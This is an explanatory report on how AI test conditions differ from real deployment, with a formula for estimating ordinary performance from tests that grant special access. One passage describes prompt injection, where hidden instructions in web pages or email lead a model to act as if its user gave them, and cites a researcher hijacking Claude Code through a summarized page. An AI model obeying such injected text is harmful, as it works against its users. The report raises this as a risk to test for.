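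ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried the preview on 100 unpublished puzzles with two amounts of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The estimated costs were about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, respectively, based on the later price of a related product, o3-pro. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

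The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower on the same set. It got 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On medium it returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

On the high setting, the released model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That score can't be compared with the preview's 87.5%, because the model tended to answer easier puzzles first. ARC Prize left that score off the leaderboard.

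The gap between the preview and the release had several causes. OpenAI confirmed that they were different models and that users would not get as much computation as the preview had. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI. The released model was also adapted for chat and other products.

Computation alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Using about 172 times as much computation raised the preview's score by 11.8 percentage points, but even with the lower amount, the preview scored 22.7 points higher than the released model on medium. The two models may also have used different amounts of computation in that comparison, so these figures can't separate the effect of computation from that of the model and its training.

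The December score was good evidence that AI could solve most of these puzzles when cost was not a constraint, but it was a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to buy access to o3, because the tested system was not for sale. ARC Prize mentioned the training on ARC-AGI puzzles and the 172-fold increase in computation in its post, but people who saw only "87.5%" could easily have expected the same from the product.

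By December 2024, a combination of cheaper programs had scored 81% on another private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which left little room to distinguish the best systems. ARC Prize released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as keeping the same format with more complex tasks. The released o3 scored under 3% on it, but that result is from April 2025 and doesn't show how well current models would do.

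### When users have more than the testers

A test can also give a model less access than its users do. Companies connect models to email, customer records and payment systems, and programmers let them run commands on their computers. A model that can only write text in a test can't delete a file or send a private document to the wrong person. The same model could do either through a lapse in judgement once it has access to files and email.

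Connections also let outsiders influence the model. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from its user. The Next Web mentions a researcher who took control of Claude Code by asking it to summarize a page. A test that includes only the user's own messages would miss this risk, however many harmful requests the model refused.

Extra tools can also change what a model can do. Booz Allen argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because the danger depends on the whole system, including the software around the model and how independently it can act. In the same report, the company also urges the US to speed up its use of AI in cyber operations, which gives the company a reason to stress the threat. But its later results support the argument. Adding a cheap piece of software overturned its ranking of the models,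 so the original order had depended partly on the tools the testers provided.

Users can also start from someone else's work. RAND observed one model saving time and money by building on another model's progress against the same system. Most tests start each attempt from a clean copy of the network, which makes the scores easier to compare but removes this advantage. A company that had only partly repaired the damage from an earlier attack could be easier to break into than the test network.

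The access testers should give a model therefore depends on the harm they are testing for. To test whether a criminal could use a model to attack a bank, they need to give it the tools a criminal could obtain. To test whether a bank's own assistant might leak customer data, they need to give it the permissions it will have at the bank, preferably with invented customers. A model that is bad at attacking banks could still cause a serious leak as a bank's assistant, because the bank will have given it data that an attacker would have to break in to get.

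## How to estimate ordinary performance from a test with special access

Readers can estimate a system's ordinary performance from a test with special access if they know how many of the questions depend on that access and how much worse the system does on those questions without it. Most studies leave out both facts. A test score of 90% might become 87.5% in ordinary use if other sources can replace that access, or 73.5% if nothing can.

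### The basic estimate

The estimate subtracts the expected loss from the test score:

*ordinary score = test score − b × (score with access − score without access)*

- The *ordinary score* is the share of the same questions that the system would answer correctly under deployment conditions.
- The *test score* is the share of all the questions that it answered correctly with the access.
- *b* is the share of questions that depend on the access, meaning that the answer could change if testers took it away.
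- The scores *with access* and *without access* cover only those dependent questions.

Removing the access changes the results only on the questions that depend on it. If those questions make up half of the test, a 10-point drop on them lowers the overall score by 5 points.

Most studies report only the test score because they ask each question under one set of conditions. To find b, testers have to record which sources or tools the system used for each question. To find the score without access, they have to remove the access and ask the dependent questions again. The broadcasters that lifted their blocks recorded which answers used their content but didn't repeat the questions after restoring the blocks.

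One study supplies both missing terms. When Han and colleagues blocked HuggingFace in their test of leaked answers, b was 0.034 and the loss on the affected questions was about 15%.

The share of answers that use the withheld source is a rough value for b. In the broadcasters' second test, it was about 0.8. Some of those answers would have been just as good without the broadcaster's articles. Counting them raises b and lowers the average loss in proportion, so the estimate doesn't change as long as both are measured on the same questions. It goes wrong if, for example, b comes from a test on world news and the loss from a test on local news.

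### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 90% of all questions correctly with the access, and also 90% of the half that depend on it. The estimate then turns on what the system can do without the access:

| Without the access, the system | Score on dependent questions | Loss | Estimated ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds good substitutes | 85% | 5 points | 90 − 0.5 × 5 = 87.5% |
| Finds nothing useful | 57% | 33 points | 90 − 0.5 × 33 = 73.5% |

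Models scored about 57% with search switched off in the Stanford test on BBC stories. Those questions were multiple choice, so switching search off could lower scores much more on questions without answer options.

Most real cases will fall between the two rows. If the system finds substitutes for 80% of the dependent questions and nothing useful for the other 20%, it will score 79.4% across all the dependent questions, and the estimate will be 84.7%.

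The larger b is, the more the substitutes matter. With b at 0.1, the two estimates would be 89.5% and 86.7%, close enough that many readers wouldn't need to know which one applied. With b at 0.7, they would be 86.5% and 66.9%. Testers should work out b first, because a low value can make a second run unnecessary.

### What decides the size of the loss

The loss from removing special access depends mainly on whether the system can get the same information elsewhere. Claude did well on the Stanford questions without citing the BBC, so a loss of a few points is plausible for widely reported news. A larger loss is more likely for local stories. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports that failures to find a relevant page clustered around local details and particular people and organizations. These failures made up 48.8% of the errors on Russian questions, where models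 often found a different story about the same subject and answered from that.

The loss also depends on how many sources block access at once. If two newspapers report a fact, a system may still find it when either one blocks access, but not when both do. Adding up the losses from tests that each remove one publisher could therefore greatly underestimate the loss when all of them block access.

Some tasks, such as cancelling an order at a particular shop, cannot be done another way. The score without access on these tasks can be close to zero. When it is, the overall loss is nearly b times the score with access.

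### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that only the access changes, but access can also affect which questions people ask. The broadcasters chose questions to suit their own coverage, while people who learn that an assistant can't read their newspaper may stop asking it about that newspaper's stories. The estimate shows how the system would do on the test's questions with the blocks in place, but ordinary users may ask easier or harder ones.

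When a source is missing, a system may also search for longer, decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training. If its searches are limited, failed requests can use up the ones it needed for other parts of the question. Testers who base b only on the sources cited could miss these effects.

A single score can also hide opposite changes in different types of error. Restoring a broadcaster's block should reduce misquotations of its articles but could increase outdated answers. If misquotations fell by 4 points and outdated answers rose by 4, the overall error rate might not change, although both changes would matter to the broadcaster and its audience. Testers should therefore estimate each type of error separately. For errors that access makes more common, the estimated ordinary rate will be lower than the rate in the test.

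Any estimate also needs a date, because the pages an assistant can open may change even when its model doesn't. OpenAI's change to its rules for ChatGPT-User and Cloudflare's new default settings both had this effect. A new licence can also give assistants access to more pages.

A test may differ from ordinary use in several ways at once, such as a better model, more computing time and open websites, and these differences can add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers test language models, calculates that if each of nine settings preserved 95% of a system's performance and the effects were independent, only 63% would remain. The paper cautions that independence is a simplification, because one setting can make up for another. For example, more computing time might help a system find a substitute for a blocked page. Testers who need an accurate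 figure should therefore change all the settings together in the second run.

#### Different users and different questions

Researchers in statistics and causal inference have studied how to apply results from one setting to another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) defines *transportability* as a license to transfer causal effects from experiments to a population that researchers can only observe. Here, the experiment is a test run with and without the special access, the effect is how much the access changes the score, and the population is ordinary users, whose questions a developer can see in its records.

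The method starts with a diagram of what influences the result, marked to show where the two settings differ. Formal rules then determine whether an effect measured in one setting can be transferred to the other, and what data the calculation needs.

Evaluators can often correct for a difference between the mix of questions in a test and the mix that users ask. Suppose that losing access costs the system 2 points on world news and 20 points on local news. If 90% of the test questions are about world news and the rest are about local news, the average loss is 3.8 points. If 40% of users' questions are about local news and the rest are about world news, their average loss is 9.2 points. Evaluators also need to reweight the test score to match users' questions, since the system may do worse on local questions even with access.

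The correction requires testers to label the questions by type and to know what users ask. It also assumes that access matters as much for local questions in the test as for those in ordinary use. That could be wrong if the test's local stories came from a capital city with many newspapers and the users live in places with only one. Some differences can't be corrected. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives examples of models that rule out a transfer.

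### When the test score is an upper bound

A score from a test with extra access is an upper bound on the ordinary score only if the access doesn't lower the system's average score on questions that depend on that access, and ordinary use gives the system no advantage that the test lacked.

Added sources can break the first condition by misleading the system, as when Copilot relied on an outdated CBC article about NATO's members. If the system in the worked example scored 93% on the dependent questions without the access and 90% with it, its ordinary score would be 91.5%, higher than its test score. Extra sources could never hurt an ideal system, which would recognize and ignore bad ones, but current systems don't do this reliably.

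Removing safeguards can also lower a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites an OpenAI report in which a model did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse may damage its performance.

The second condition fails when testers grant access but also take something away, as they do with a fixed corpus or an offline cyber test.

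The bound is most secure when testers supply only documents they have checked, because little in them can mislead the system. Even then, it applies to the system's true success rate, not to the measured score. A system that gets 90 of 100 questions right could plausibly have a true rate from about 83% to 94%.

### A study that would measure the gap

The best way to measure the loss is to ask the same systems the same questions on the same days, with access on and off in random order. Repeating the questions removes differences in difficulty. Using the same days limits the effect of new events and model updates. Random order prevents bias from, for example, always testing without access first, when fewer outlets have covered the story.

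Using the same questions with and without access also makes the result more precise. Suppose a system gets 180 of 200 questions right with access and 170 without. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But if the questions were the same, and the system got 14 of them right only with access and 4 right only without it, the margin would be about 4 points. That would be fairly good evidence of a loss, though the loss could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points.

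Publishers are well placed to run this study because they control the blocks in robots.txt and their firewalls, and they know which of their articles contain the answers. Broadcasters have already lifted and restored such blocks for a test, so the main extra work would be collecting and reviewing a second set of answers. A publisher could reduce that work by starting with factual questions that are quick to check.

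Slow indexes and stored copies of pages would make the two conditions more alike, so the study would underestimate the loss. Suppose the true loss is 10 points, but the assistant can reach 70% of the relevant articles when the site is open and 20% when it is closed. The measured loss would be about 5 points.

Waiting after each switch would reduce this error, but longer waits make it harder to compare the conditions on the same days. There are several ways around this:

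- A group of publishers could draw lots so that about half are open at any time, with each publisher switching only every few weeks.
- A single publisher could open a random half of its new articles and compare questions about open and closed articles from the same day. It would no longer be comparing the same questions, so it would need more of them.
- An AI developer could run two copies of its assistant on the same index and remove the publisher's pages from one copy's search results. This would avoid the wait, but the publisher would have to let the developer index its site.

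None of the main news tests used this design. The Tow Center compared different publishers, and the Stanford researchers switched off all search, not just access to the BBC. Han and colleagues came closest by blocking one site, but they did it to measure leaked test answers.

### What current guidance requires

Recent guidance recommends that testers describe the access they grant, and some of it recommends matching that access to ordinary use. Very little recommends estimating how much performance differs between the two.

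#### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most specific rules on matching access. Its safety chapter gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must draw out a model's capabilities in testing at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Test conditions must also match the model's expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" (scaffolding is the software around the model). To judge what use to expect, developers must consider how similar models are already used as well as their own plans.

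These two requirements can call for different tests, because attackers and ordinary business users have different tools and safeguards.

The code also requires *external validity*, meaning that test results are a suitable guide to the model's behavior outside the test. Developers can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, according to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They must also report to the EU's AI Office how they brought out the model's abilities, what access they gave evaluators, and how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the fully elicited model. That comparison resembles the estimate's with-and-without comparison, but it concerns risk, and the code doesn't prescribe a formula.

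Developers must update their reports if new tools, more computing power or new uses undermine their reasons for judging the risks acceptable. This requirement helps when b changes over time.

The code covers only large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it wouldn't require a test of how an assistant handles news. The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. Compliance is also hard to judge from outside, because developers send the full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

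#### Reporting standards

STREAM calls for more detail than the EU code about the tested model. A report must state whether the tested version is the one the developer released, which safeguards were on, and whether the model had tools such as web search. If the developer tested only other versions, the report gets full credit only if it estimates how their capabilities differ from the released model's. None of the other documents comes as close to requiring an estimate of transfer, though a short description in words is enough. STREAM also recommends testing with and without safeguards, and its checklist includes results under alternative conditions.

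*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives broader guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers whose members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. The paper advises testers to reflect the conditions of use as far as practical, to record whether safeguards are on, and to justify that choice. It also recommends switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it, so that models can't look up the answers. This is sensible for a test of knowledge, but it would remove a normal part of the product in a test of an assistant that searches the web.

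The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow all of it without telling readers how the score relates to ordinary use. It builds on a draft from the US standards agency NIST that also covers analysis and reporting. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 and described the draft's practices as preliminary.

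Many academic papers don't report basic test settings. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of those available in full text gave the date of the test. Among full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Without such details, readers can't tell what access a test score reflects, so they can't adjust the score to account for that access. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that journals and funders could require.

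#### Checklists for agent tests

Advice on building agent tests can make the tests less like deployment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which recommends freezing the test environment and not relying on live websites, because changes to the sites can break tasks. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, making one agent's score on that section 28 points too low.

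Freezing the environment fixes this problem but also removes the blocks and bot checks that agents meet on live sites. The checklist partly makes up for this with an item on reporting evidence, including numbers, of how a test's unavoidable limitations affect its results. An estimate of how much performance drops in ordinary use would fit well there. When the checklist came out, eight of the ten tests examined for it fell short of this standard because they didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

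Researchers still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents that try to improve on published scientific models, reports how its test meets each part. The agents worked in isolated copies of checked software setups and couldn't see the final test data. These precautions make the scores a more trustworthy measure of performance under the test's conditions, but a scientist would still need to know whether an agent would have the same data, software and computing power in an ordinary laboratory.

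### The best-equipped system or the product as sold

A test of the best-equipped system shows what it can do with everything it needs. Developers need this to decide what to improve, and the result doesn't become outdated every time a website changes its settings.

Testing this way also protects against the common opposite mistake of testing a weak setup and drawing conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested models well behind the best ones available at the time. A reader who applied such a paper's results to a current product with search and a reasoning mode could greatly underestimate it.

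A test of the product as sold, without special access, measures what someone who uses it today will get. It includes failures from blocks, poor search, filters and default settings, which users experience whether or not the model caused them. The Stanford researchers used each developer's own search tool for this reason. The results are the better guide for buying an assistant or judging its effect on the public. However, a low score doesn't show what went wrong, and a new licence or default setting can quickly make the score outdated.

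Whether to test with ordinary or special access depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and neither choice is more rigorous in general. A school checking whether students will get accurate answers about local elections should test the free product with the blocks in place, while a government checking whether a new model could help attack a power grid should remove the safeguards and provide good tools.

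When both questions matter, testers can run the full test with access and then repeat only a random sample of the dependent questions without it. In a test of 1,000 questions with b at 0.5, they might repeat 200 of the 500 dependent ones. If that measured the loss to within 4 points, as in the paired example, it would add only about 2 points of uncertainty to the estimated ordinary score, because the loss affects half of the questions.
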